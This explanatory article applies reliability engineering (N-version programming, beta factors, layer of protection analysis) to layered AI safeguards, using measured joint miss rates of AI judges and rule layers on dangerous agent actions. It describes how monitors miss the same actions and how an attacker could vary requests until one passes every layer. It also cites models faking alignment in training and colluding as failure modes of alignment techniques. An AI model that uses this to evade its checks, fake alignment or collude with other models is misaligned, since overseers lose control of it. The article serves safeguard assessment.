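Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those cases. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

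Applying the β₃ formula from the transmitter example to the published counts, with the 27 versions treated as one group, gives a β of 1.8 per cent. That would be excellent for a pair of valves, but the average version fails on only 0.07 per cent of cases, so independent versions would fail together far less often. If a system needed only one of two versions to be right, adding the second would reduce failures by a factor of about 54 on average, compared with about 1,900 if versions failed independently. One version caused half of all the failures, and β would probably be higher without it.

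Versions with the same fault did not always fail on the same cases. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, but computer rounding makes this untrue in borderline cases. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but these coincided on only eight cases. Two other programmers forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This made one version fail 231 times and the other 37 times, and the first failed on every case where the second did. Reviewers who find a common fault in the code therefore cannot tell how often the versions will fail together without running them on the same cases.

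Knight and Leveson tested one fairly small program, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their studies. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, and did not claim that it doesn't work. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* likewise describes the experiment as a test of one hypothesis, that versions fail independently.

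### Why separate work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can produce versions that fail on the same cases. They assumed only that some cases are harder than others.

Suppose a large population of programmers could each write a version of a program. Let θ(x) be the fraction of their versions that would fail on case x, and let E be the average over the cases that occur in use. A version chosen at random then fails with probability E[θ].

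Now choose two versions separately. On case x, both fail with probability θ(x)², because the choice of one version has no influence on the choice of the other. Averaging over the cases gives

Pr(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step uses the definition of variance. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate only the squared mean, so the error would equal the variance. The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard. Otherwise, joint failures are more likely than the analyst calculated.

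Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with coins. Under one condition, two coins each show tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26 instead of 0.25.

The effect is much larger for reliable software. In one of their invented examples, no version fails on almost 99 per cent of cases, and only a tenth of the versions fail on even the hardest cases. A single version fails with probability 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. Two versions both fail with probability 6.0 × 10⁻⁶, about 145 times the probability if they failed independently. A designer using majority voting would need 17 versions to bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹, compared with five under the assumption of independence.

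Adding versions can make a majority vote worse. If 60 per cent of programmers would get a certain kind of case wrong, the majority is more likely to be wrong on it when there are more versions.

Eckhardt and Lee's theorem describes an average over all the pairs of versions that the programmers might have written. A particular pair may fail on entirely different cases or on exactly the same ones. The theorem is therefore a reason not to assume independence, but an assessor can find out how dependent a pair's failures are only by testing that pair.

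### The case as the shared cause

Eckhardt and Lee's model is a Bayesian network with the case as its shared cause. Once the case is known, the failures of two separately chosen versions are independent, just as the two valves' failures are independent once the state of the hydraulic fluid is known. In the valve example, the square of the mean failure probability is 0.77 × 10⁻⁴ and the variance between clean and contaminated fluid is 4.38 × 10⁻⁴, which add up to the 5.15 × 10⁻⁴ calculated earlier. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* makes the same connection by extending a hardware model in which a component's failure probability varies with its operating environment.

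A hard case, unlike contaminated fluid, arrives with the demand itself, so nobody can find and remove it beforehand. Testing the versions on easy cases does not reveal it.

The joint failure rate also depends on the mix of cases. Two versions that rarely fail together in one use may do so much more often in another, even if the programs are unchanged, because hard cases are more common there.

### Deliberately different methods

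In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the teams were free to choose how they worked, so all the versions came from the same population and the same cases were hard for every team. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls this forced diversity, because a higher design authority requires the teams to work differently.

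Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x). Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the resulting formula for a model that writes code and another that checks it, but it applies to any two methods:

Pr(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. It can also be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. If the cases that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the covariance is negative and the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

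Suppose half of the cases are of type 1 and half of type 2. Method A fails on 2 per cent of type 1 cases and 18 per cent of type 2 cases, and method B's failure rates are the reverse. Each method fails on 10 per cent of cases overall.

| Pair | Both fail, type 1 | Both fail, type 2 | Both fail, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions by method A | 0.04% | 3.24% | 1.64% |
| One by each method | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
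| Independent failures | – | – | 1.00% |

The channels in all three rows have the same individual reliability, so testing channels one at a time could not distinguish the rows. Littlewood and Miller's result also does not guarantee that every difference in method helps. Two teams may, for example, use different programming languages and still find the same geometry difficult.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

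A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it write, run and correct programs. Agents can cheaply produce many versions of a program, and developers can vary the model, the software around it and the programming language from one version to the next. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used coding agents to repeat the 1986 experiment with the original specification.

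They combined 23 models in five agent systems with three languages, Pascal, Python and Rust. This gave 69 programs, and 48 of them passed the same kind of 200-case screening. The researchers then ran those 48 on a million random cases.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions admitted | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
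| Cases on which at least two versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 126 | 115 |

A larger share of the agents' versions than of the students' had no failures. The agents' versions also failed together less often than the students' did, but still 3.7 times as often as expected if versions failed independently. The 21 agent versions with at least one failure form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both versions failed on exactly the same cases. Many of those 121 pairs combined different languages or different agent systems.

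Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is too large if the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle. Ron and colleagues traced a smaller group of failures to an ambiguity in the specification. Knight and Leveson had not thought that the specification caused the common faults in their experiment.

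Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three versions and let the majority decide. The average group failed on 131 cases, compared with 387 for the average single version, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed. Ron and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

However, the averages overstate the benefit of voting for a typical version, because the worst version alone caused more than half of all the failures. The other 47 failed on about 173 cases on average, much closer to the 131 for a group of three. Voting is very effective against one bad version whose failures the others do not share, but it gives no protection when two of the three have made the same mistake with circles. The worst groups still failed on 419 cases.

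The experiment also uses only one specification and one program from each combination of model, agent system and language. Ghanem mentions a second replication with coding agents in 2026, which also found many common failures.

### Shared errors across language models

Different companies train their language models on overlapping public text, so the models' errors may not be independent. Two studies from 2025 compared those errors directly. One of them, *Correlated errors in large language models* by Kim, Garg and colleagues, found that when two models from different vendors were both wrong, they usually gave the same wrong answer, according to Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026).

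This is more agreement than random mistakes would produce. In a multiple-choice test with three equally tempting wrong answers, two models that both err would choose the same one a third of the time. But an assessor needs to know how often both safeguards are wrong, and the observed agreement rate does not translate directly into that joint miss rate. A safeguard that can only stop or allow a request has one way to miss a dangerous case, so two safeguards that both miss it always agree.

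In *Great models think alike and this undermines AI oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes, after allowing for chance agreement. Ghanem and Yang report that these errors became more correlated as models became more capable, and that models that shared more errors were worse at overseeing one another. If this trend holds, two more capable judges may each miss fewer cases, but a larger share of the cases they miss will be the same.

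To measure shared failures between a model that writes code and one that checks it, Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from other sources. If the checker misses 20 per cent of the writer's flaws and 10 per cent of the others, the ratio is 2, and an estimate based on the 10 per cent rate would give half the actual number of the writer's flaws that escape. Calculating the ratio requires known flaws of both kinds.

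### AI judges and a rule layer on 560 dangerous actions

An AI agent with access to tools can delete a database in a single step, so operators often check each action before it runs, using fixed rules, a language model acting as a judge, or both. Yang's October 2026 preprint measures how often such checks miss the same action.

The test set has 1,119 written examples of agent actions, 560 of which are labelled dangerous enough to block. The rule layer compares the text of an action with 174 patterns and uses no language model. Four judges read the same action. Three are Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the fourth is recorded as GPT-5.5. Each safeguard returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or human review. In the table, an action counts as missed if the verdict was allow or warn.

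| Pair | Missed by each | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 59 and 59 | 29 (5.2%) | 6.2 (1.1%) |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 59 and 95 | 43 (7.7%) | 10.0 (1.8%) |
| Opus and Sonnet | 59 and 95 | 49 (8.8%) | 10.0 (1.8%) |
| Rules and Haiku | 75 and 59 | 9 (1.6%) | 7.9 (1.4%) |
| Rules and Opus | 75 and 59 | 7 (1.3%) | 7.9 (1.4%) |
| Rules and Sonnet | 75 and 95 | 10 (1.8%) | 12.7 (2.3%) |

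Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, using both would have reduced the misses more than ninefold, but it only halved them. The rule layer missed more actions than either judge, but adding it to either one reduced the misses more than adding the other judge did, because the rule layer mostly missed different actions.

Yang expresses each result as the number of independent layers that would have the same joint miss rate. If g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates,

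Equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For Haiku and Opus this is ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers, and for the rules and Opus it is about 2.1. The measure describes only dependence, not how good the safeguards are. Two safeguards that each miss half of all cases independently would count as two full layers but still let a quarter of the cases through.

Yang also tested a judge from another company, a DeepSeek model, on two of the three collections that make up the test set. Its errors were still correlated with those of all four other judges, and each pair it formed with them was worth between 1.3 and 1.4 layers.

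The miss rate also depends on how "review" verdicts, which refer an action to a human, are counted. The GPT-5.5 judge returned this verdict on 47 of the dangerous actions. It missed 1.4 per cent of all dangerous actions if a referral counts as a catch, but 9.8 per cent if it does not. Yang reports that this choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. An assessor should therefore count a referral as a catch only where somebody is available to deal with it.

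### The judge pair as a beta factor

Yang does not calculate a β, but the formula for two channels with fixed failure probabilities gives one. With Q = 0.105 and a joint miss rate of 0.052,

0.052 = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

has the solution β ≈ 0.46. This is more than four times the 10 per cent maximum in Annex D. The simpler ratio of joint misses to Haiku's misses, 29/59, is 49 per cent, but that includes a few coincidences that would occur even between independent judges.

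If the individual miss rates are exact, β could be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.69, given the statistical uncertainty in the 29 joint misses. The estimate also applies only to this pair. The rule layer and Opus have slightly fewer joint misses than independence predicts, which would make β zero for them.

Varying difficulty explains the judges' joint misses without any event that disables both. Suppose 20 per cent of dangerous actions are hard and each judge misses half of them, while it misses only 0.6 per cent of the rest. Once the type of action is known, the two judges err independently. Then

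One judge misses: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.006 = 10.5%

Both judges miss: 0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 0.006² = 5.0%

Both results are close to the measured values. In the beta-factor version, by contrast, every judge misses the same 4.9 per cent or so of actions, and all other misses are independent. Sonnet's overall miss rate of 17 per cent provides a rough check on the two explanations. If Sonnet misses 0.6 per cent of the easy actions, that rate implies it misses about 82 per cent of the hard ones.

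| Judges | Actions all of them missed | Predicted, beta factor | Predicted, 20% hard actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 43 | 31 | 46 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 49 | 31 | 46 |
| All three | 26 | 27 | 23 |

The hard-action model is a better fit for the two pairs that include Sonnet, while the beta-factor model is slightly closer for all three judges together. The actions probably vary in difficulty, with some that nearly every judge misses. Sonnet missed 26 of the 29 actions that both Haiku and Opus had missed, so a third judge of this kind added very little.

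The hard-action model also shows how the joint miss rate changes with the mix of actions. The same two judges would both miss about 1.3 per cent of dangerous actions if 5 per cent of those actions were hard, and 10 per cent if 40 per cent were hard. β would stay between about 0.40 and 0.46. An assessor with a good estimate of β therefore still needs each judge's miss rate in the intended use.

This evidence does not show whether the judges miss these actions because they share a blind spot from their training or because the actions are difficult for any reader. Yang tried to separate the two explanations by grouping the actions by how many other safeguards had missed them. Difficulty measured this way accounted for 32 to 62 per cent of the excess joint misses, depending on which safeguards were used to measure it and how referrals were counted. Yang concludes that the data cannot determine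 what share is due to difficulty.

### How far the rule-layer result can be trusted

The low joint miss rate for the rules and a judge is encouraging, and Littlewood and Miller's model plausibly explains it. Matching text against patterns is very different from judging the meaning of an action, so different actions should be hard for each method. Yang nevertheless states that the study did not establish independence.

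The reason is that only seven of the 560 cases were joint misses, which is compatible with a true joint miss rate of about 0.5 to 2.6 per cent. At the upper end, β would be about 12 per cent if it multiplies the geometric mean of the two miss rates.

Yang also tested for independence with odds ratios, which compare a judge's odds of missing an action that the rules missed with its odds of missing one that they caught. A ratio of 1 means independence. To pass, the 90 per cent interval had to lie between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairings of the rules with a judge passed. For example, the interval was 0.37 to 1.79 for Opus and 0.31 to 10.02 for GPT-5.5. All four met a second, looser criterion, but so did a pair of judges whose errors were clearly correlated, so Yang did not accept this as evidence of independence.

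The rule layer's miss rate is less certain than its dependence on the judges. Its developers tuned the rules on one of the three collections and added rules after seeing cases from another. The layer missed about 6 per cent of the dangerous actions in each of these two collections. It missed 53 per cent in the third, which covers cloud services and other areas outside the default rules. Even if their errors are independent, a safeguard that misses half of the dangerous actions only halves the number that another safeguard misses.

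Improving the rules did not necessarily improve the combination of rules and judges. Additional rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth, counting referrals as misses. But when combined with any three of the four judges, the larger rule set stopped no more actions than the original rules did, because the judges already caught the actions that the new rules caught. Better valves brought the hydraulic-fluid pair little benefit for the same reason.

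Yang's results were weaker on 558 risky code samples from another research team. Each safeguard missed most of them. The rule pairs were about midway between independence and the strongest dependence their miss rates allow, though the judge pairs were still more dependent. The favourable result for rules and judges may therefore hold only where both are reasonably good at the task.

Changing the model can also change the individual miss rates. When Yang repeated the test with an older version of Sonnet, the misses fell from 95 to 21, but the difference between rule pairs and judge pairs remained. In the main test, the provider answered 50 of the 112 batches sent to Opus with a different version from the one requested. Anyone making such measurements should record which version answered each request, because otherwise the result may describe a safeguard that is no longer in use.

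The largest gap concerns deliberate attacks, because the test actions were written in advance and nobody adapted them to the safeguards. An adversary who learns what gets through will not choose actions at random from the same mix, so a joint miss rate of 1.3 per cent in this test does not predict the rate under attack. Yang cites one study that did include an adaptive adversary, *Layered LLM defenses as an ensemble* by Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026). It examined seven defences around a single model and found positive correlations, from 0.30 to 0.75, in all fifteen pairs it could measure. However, all seven defences depended on the same model, so the study does not show how a separate rule layer would perform.

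More test cases would narrow the statistical uncertainty, but only up to a point. One of Yang's collections contains 129 dangerous actions, and in no pairing did the rules and the judge both miss the same one. That result is still compatible with a joint miss rate of up to 2.8 per cent. To support a claim of one joint miss in a million, an assessor would need about three million representative dangerous cases with no joint misses. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly concluded that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software.

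## Deciding how much credit a set of AI safeguards deserves

Assessors usually need to decide whether two AI safeguards that each stop nine out of ten dangerous cases can be counted as stopping 99 out of 100 together. Few assessments need to show a joint miss rate as low as one in a million. Analysts at process plants face the same question about combining alarms, control systems and shutdown systems, and they have rules for when they may multiply the individual miss rates.

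### When a plant may multiply its layers

In a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the analyst multiplies the frequency of an initiating event, such as a pump failure, by the PFD of every safeguard that could stop it from causing harm. If the result is above the tolerable frequency, the plant needs more risk reduction. In a Hazards 30 conference paper, Chambers describes how the analyst converts this requirement into a PFD for the safety function.

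The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently of one another and of the initiating event. Primatech's *Common Cause Failure in SIL Determination* calls this a fundamental assumption of LOPA. It warns that inexperienced teams sometimes miss shared causes and so accept risks that are too high. Some shared causes, such as a common location or the same staff, are hard to remove.

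According to the safety consultancy Kenexis, a safeguard gets credit only if it is independent, suits the specific hazard, resists tampering, and can be tested and audited. The plant must also control changes to it.

IEC 61511 limits the credit an analyst may give the ordinary control system, which keeps the plant running and usually does not meet the safety standard. As a protection layer, it may be credited with a risk reduction factor of at most 10 (a PFD of 0.1). The analyst may also count it no more than twice in a scenario, including once if it caused the problem. In an example from Kenexis, a furnace heats liquid in tubes, which can burst if the liquid stops flowing. The control system displays the alarm for hot tubes and can also turn the burners down. The analyst may credit both the operator's response to the alarm and the burner control if a pump failure stopped the flow, but only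 one of them if a control system fault did.

Kenexis supports the limit of two with fault-tree calculations in which the layers share only the central processor. As an invented example, suppose the processor fails with probability 0.001, and the separate sensors, cards and valves of each layer fail with probability 0.09.

| Layers that use the processor | All of them fail | Risk reduction factor |
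|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.09 = 0.091 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.09² = 0.0091 | 110 |
| 3 | 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.09³ = 0.0017 | 580 |

Two layers reach a factor of 100, but three fall well short of 1,000. A backup controller does not solve the problem because it takes over only if something detects the first controller's failure, and it shares firmware and other parts with the first.

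The second edition of the standard adds requirements when instruments alone must reduce a risk by a factor of 10,000 or more. According to Kenexis, designers must first reconsider using a safer process or safeguards without instruments, and then re-examine common causes of failure. If instruments must still provide the full reduction, designers must quantify the dependencies between the systems.

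The independence rule applies to people too. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, lists three cases in which HSE would refuse credit for an operator's response: when the operator relies on the control system's sensor and alarm, acts through another layer's valve, or has other demands on their time.

### A separator with a fire as the shared cause

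Unnikrishnan, Shrihari and Siddiqui, in *Analysis of Independent Protection Layers and Safety Instrumented System*, turn such an analysis into a Bayesian network. Their example is a vessel that separates oil from gas. A pressure surge arrives from a well 0.1 times a year, the conditions for an accident are present with probability 0.1, and the control system fails with probability 0.1. Multiplying these gives 10⁻³ accidents a year.

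The researchers then add 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ for the failure of a relief valve, which is unusual. A relief valve that fails to open does not cause a surge, so an analyst would normally multiply by its probability of failure on demand (PFD). The addition brings the total to 1.2 × 10⁻³ a year. The tolerable frequency is 10⁻⁶ a year, so the shutdown function needs a PFD of about 8.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is in the SIL 3 band.

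The next step is to add a fire to the network as a shared cause. The fire is present with probability 0.02 and has an 80 per cent chance of damaging the air lines and cables of both the control valve and the shutdown valve. In the published network, adding it raises the control layer's failure probability from 0.10 to 0.105 and the accident figure from 0.0012 to 0.0013. Unnikrishnan and colleagues call the change very minor but note that it could sometimes affect the required SIL.

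The change is small because the network gives the shutdown valve no credit. Its PFD is 1, since the purpose is to find out how reliable the valve has to be, and a fire cannot worsen a valve that the calculation already treats as failed. The effect appears once the valve receives credit. With the paper's own figure of 0.0008 for the shutdown valve, the probability that both valves fail is

Without the fire: 0.1 × 0.0008 = 8 × 10⁻⁵

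With the fire: 0.016 + 0.984 × 8 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²

The fire makes a joint failure about 200 times as likely. If the fire disables the control valve whenever it damages the lines, that valve on its own has a 0.114 probability of failing, slightly above the published figure. Adding a shutdown valve with a PFD in the SIL 3 band then reduces the probability of failure only about sevenfold.

These inputs are illustrative, and the true effect could be much smaller, because many shutdown valves close when they lose air or power. But the order of the steps matters for AI safeguards too, because an analyst who adds a shared cause to one safeguard at a time, before crediting the others, will miss almost all of the shared cause's effect.

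### Which plant assumptions carry over

The β and PFD calculations assume that failures are random, channels are alike, failure rates are stable, tests reveal faults, and demands are not targeted at weaknesses. None of these assumptions fully holds for AI safeguards.

A valve can fail at random, closing one day and sticking the next, but a text filter fails systematically, missing the same request every time until somebody changes the filter. Language models are less consistent than text filters, but their failures are not random in the way that valve failures are. When Yang had three judges reassess about 100 actions one at a time, instead of in batches of about ten, 84 to 90 per cent of the verdicts stayed the same.

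An analyst therefore cannot use a β of 5 or 10 per cent from the IEC checklist for two AI judges. The checklist's values assume that other measures have dealt with systematic failures, which are the main problem with AI safeguards. The checklist gives credit for measures such as separate cable routes, which do not stop two models from misreading the same command. The analyst also cannot reuse a β measured on one pair of safeguards for another pair, because the estimates from Yang's data ranged from zero to nearly a half.

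A probability of failure per demand can still be meaningful, because which case comes next is a matter of chance. Suppose 2 per cent of the dangerous requests in a particular use get past a filter. The next dangerous request then has a 2 per cent chance of getting past, even though the filter's response to each request is fixed. If 1,000 such requests arrive in a year, about 20 will get past. Eckhardt and Lee used this average for software, and it can replace the PFD in a LOPA. It depends on both the safeguard and the mix of cases, so an assessor has to state both. It does not depend on a test interval, so testing twice as often does not halve it.

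The beta-factor model assumes like channels, but safeguards often have very different miss rates. If a referral to a human counts as a catch, the GPT-5.5 judge missed 8 of the 560 dangerous actions in Yang's test and Sonnet missed 95. The five actions that both missed are 63 per cent of GPT-5.5's misses and 5 per cent of Sonnet's, so no single β describes the pair.

An AI safeguard's failure rate may not be stable. A valve usually deteriorates over months or years, but a provider can replace a model overnight. A different version of Opus answered 50 of Yang's batches, and 36 of these substitutions were visible only in the field that recorded the version. The substitutions affected 79 per cent of the dangerous actions in one collection and 32 per cent in another, which could have distorted a comparison between the two. The same version also gave different results under different test conditions.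 Opus 4.8 missed 48 dangerous actions in one run and 72 in another.

Proof testing and repair restore a valve to working order, but a test case mainly shows how an AI safeguard handles that case. After developers fix a miss, repeating that case provides little evidence about how the safeguard will handle untested ones.

Test cases can also contain clues to the correct answer. Yang's collections include human-written descriptions, and 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contain a telltale word. A DeepSeek judge stopped all 87 dangerous actions in one collection when it could see the descriptions, but missed seven when it couldn't. Yang's main test therefore withheld the descriptions from the judges.

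High pressure in a physical plant does not adapt to the safeguards, but an attacker can vary a request to an AI system until one version gets through. If 1.3 per cent of versions pass every safeguard, an attacker trying versions at random needs about 80 tries on average to find one that works, and can then reuse it.

A probability per demand therefore suits an agent's ordinary mistakes and misuse by people who do not adapt. For determined attackers, the assessor needs a separate test in which skilled people or programs try to defeat the complete set of safeguards. The assessor should measure how much time and access they need, because a miss rate would depend on how many attempts they make.

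### Dung and Mai on alignment techniques

Developers also rely on the model's training to prevent harm, and training methods can share weaknesses too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the common-cause argument to alignment techniques, which aim to stop AI systems from causing harm.

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques with seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Three of the techniques are cheap enough for wide use:

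- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the better ones
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model supplies ratings
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model

According to Dung and Mai, all three may fail under the same five conditions:

- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in a sudden jump.
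- A model pretends to be aligned while it is in training.
- Training on a narrow harmful task makes the model misbehave more widely.
- Checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

The two techniques that use AI supervisors can also fail if models collude. Dung and Mai attribute most of the overlap in failure modes to the training process that all three techniques share. In plant safety analysis, that process would be called a coupling factor.

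Other techniques have different weaknesses. In debate, two models argue before a human judge, which may expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity and avoids most of the conditions that could make debate fail. The two could complement each other if developers can combine them. But both depend on good behaviour carrying over to new situations, as does every other technique in the comparison except Scientist AI, a proposed system that would answer questions without pursuing goals.

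Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on the three common techniques carries high risk. They also argue that research should often favour a technique with different weaknesses, even if it fails more often by itself. A hypothetical case shows why. If an existing technique fails in 10 per cent of cases, and a second also fails in 10 per cent but shares half of those failures, both fail in 5 per cent of cases. If the second technique instead fails independently in 20 per cent of cases, both fail in only 2 per cent.

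However, two techniques exposed to the same condition will not necessarily fail together. Suppose a condition is present 10 per cent of the time, and each technique then fails with probability 0.3, independently of the other. If they never fail otherwise, each fails 3 per cent of the time and both fail 0.9 per cent of the time. That joint failure rate is ten times what it would be if the techniques were fully independent, but the second technique still works in 70 per cent of the cases where the first fails. Dung and Mai's table contains no such probabilities, so readers cannot calculate a joint failure rate from it.

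Dung and Mai's classification is open to dispute. In iterated amplification, a human divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems and then trains a stronger one on the results. Their table shows this technique as having no exposure to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They call their analysis exploratory and expect later evidence to change it.

Several training techniques applied to one model are also not separate channels, since a later round of training can undo an earlier one. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, although they consider them promising additions because they work differently. Someone assessing monitors can still use their list as a set of shared causes to look for. For example, a monitor trained from the same base model as the agent it checks may have several of the same weaknesses.

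### What a safety case has to report

Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to defence in depth, the use of several protections in case one fails, when describing their approach to safety. That principle does not tell us how often the protections will fail together, and few measurements have been published. By October 2026, Yang had found only one earlier study of correlated failures within a set of AI defences, and none of the papers Yang reviewed on systems for controlling agents' actions measured them.

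If a developer's safety case gives only a list of layers and a catch rate for each, the full set deserves no more credit than the best layer would alone. To justify more, the developer has to report how many dangerous cases it ran through the complete set and how many got past every layer. An assessor who receives only the list can ask for those two numbers or produce them with the following procedure.

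### Define a miss

The assessor first decides what counts as a dangerous case and what counts as stopping it. A warning counts as a miss if the action still proceeds, and so does a referral that nobody handles before the action runs.

The joint miss rate can depend heavily on whether referrals to a reviewer count as catches. The GPT-5.5 and Haiku judges together missed 6 of Yang's 560 dangerous actions if referrals count, and 31 if they do not. The difference is 25 referred actions, which only the reviewer could stop. If reviewers stopped 80 per cent of them, five would get through, and the joint miss rate would be 11 out of 560, or 2.0 per cent.

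The British regulator's three questions about operators also apply to reviewers. Someone who reads only the judge's summary depends on the judge, and someone who approves hundreds of actions an hour has other demands on their time. The assessor can measure the reviewers' catch rate by inserting known dangerous actions among the real referrals.

### List what the safeguards share

The next step is to find features that could make several safeguards miss the same case. The examples below are hypothetical.

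| Shared feature | How it could cause a joint miss | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Two judges built from one model misread the same command | Replace one judge with an unrelated model and compare the joint misses |
| Training data | Two companies' models learned from the same incorrect advice | Test both on topics where common advice is wrong |
| Prompt | The instructions to every judge omit one type of danger | Repeat a sample of cases with different instructions |
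| Input | Software cuts off a long action before any judge receives it | Place the dangerous part at the end |
| Platform | The checking service fails and actions run unchecked | Switch the service off and see whether actions stop |
| People | One team writes both the rules and the test cases | Ask another team to write cases |

The platform row corresponds to choosing a valve that closes when it loses power. If software blocks every action it cannot check, an outage stops work but lets nothing dangerous through. A second copy of the same judge on another server, like a backup controller, keeps the service running but is likely to make the same mistakes as the first.

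A suspected cause of joint failures may turn out to matter little. Yang examined whether encoded or indirect commands made two judges fail together, and found that judges failed together less often on these commands than on other actions. The evidence was thin, because no pair of judges jointly missed more than three such commands. Every judge also used the same prompt template, so it is unclear from the study how much of their correlation came from the prompt.

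If the assessor can measure how often a cause is present, they can add it to a Bayesian network and use a residual β for the other causes. Otherwise, the list is mainly useful for choosing test cases.

### Measure the complete set

The test cases should match the intended use, and nobody should have used them to tune any of the safeguards. Every safeguard has to assess every case, even if an earlier one has already blocked it. Otherwise the record will not show which safeguards miss the same cases.

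A safeguard's own miss rate is a poor guide to how much it adds to a set. When referrals count as misses, Yang's three Anthropic judges together failed to stop 32 of the 560 dangerous actions. The table shows the effect of adding one more safeguard to these three.

| Added safeguard | Its own miss rate | Further actions stopped | Actions still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 judge | 9.8% | 13 | 19 |
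| Rule layer | 13.9% | 28 | 4 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 | 30 |

The judge had the lowest miss rate, but the rule layer stopped more than twice as many of the remaining actions. The blocklist also used fixed rules but added almost nothing, so a safeguard that uses a different method still adds little if it rarely works.

### Bound the joint miss rate

Without a joint test, the only safe assumption is that the other safeguards also miss every case the best one misses. The joint miss rate then equals the best safeguard's own rate, which is the highest it can be. Three safeguards that each miss 10 per cent of cases would together miss 0.1 per cent if they were independent, but their separate test results show only that together they miss no more than 10 per cent.

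A joint test can support a lower figure, provided that the assessor allows for chance. If the true joint miss rate is p, the probability of no joint misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The rules and judges never both missed the same action among the 129 dangerous ones, so the upper limit on their joint miss rate is 2.3 per cent. This is lower than the 2.8 per cent given earlier, which is the upper end of a two-sided interval and so allows for error in both directions. The one-sided figure is used here because a safety claim needs only an upper limit.

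The number of cases required rises quickly as the claim becomes stronger:

| Joint misses in the test | Cases needed to show 1% | Cases needed to show 0.1% | Cases needed to show 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

The assessor should fix the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good enough would make the limit too low. A safeguard that misses one case will probably miss slightly altered copies of it, so those copies do not count as separate cases.

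For two pairs from Yang's test, the possible claims are far apart. This table counts referrals as catches.

| Basis for the claim | Rules and Opus | Haiku and Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Separate miss rates multiplied | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Joint misses observed | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Upper limit from the joint misses | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Upper limit for the best safeguard alone | 12.9% | 12.9% |

Multiplication would give the two judges a risk reduction factor of 90, but the upper limit from the joint test supports only 14. For the rules and Opus, multiplication would give 71 and the joint test supports 43. Based on the joint test, that pair therefore deserves much more credit than either safeguard alone, even without proof that their failures are independent.

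These limits apply only to the mix of cases they were calculated from. In the collection that covers cloud services, the worst of the four pairings of the rules with a judge missed 3 of 87 dangerous actions. This gives an upper limit of 8.7 per cent on the miss rate, which supports a factor of about 12. An operator whose agent mainly manages cloud services should use that factor instead of the pooled one.

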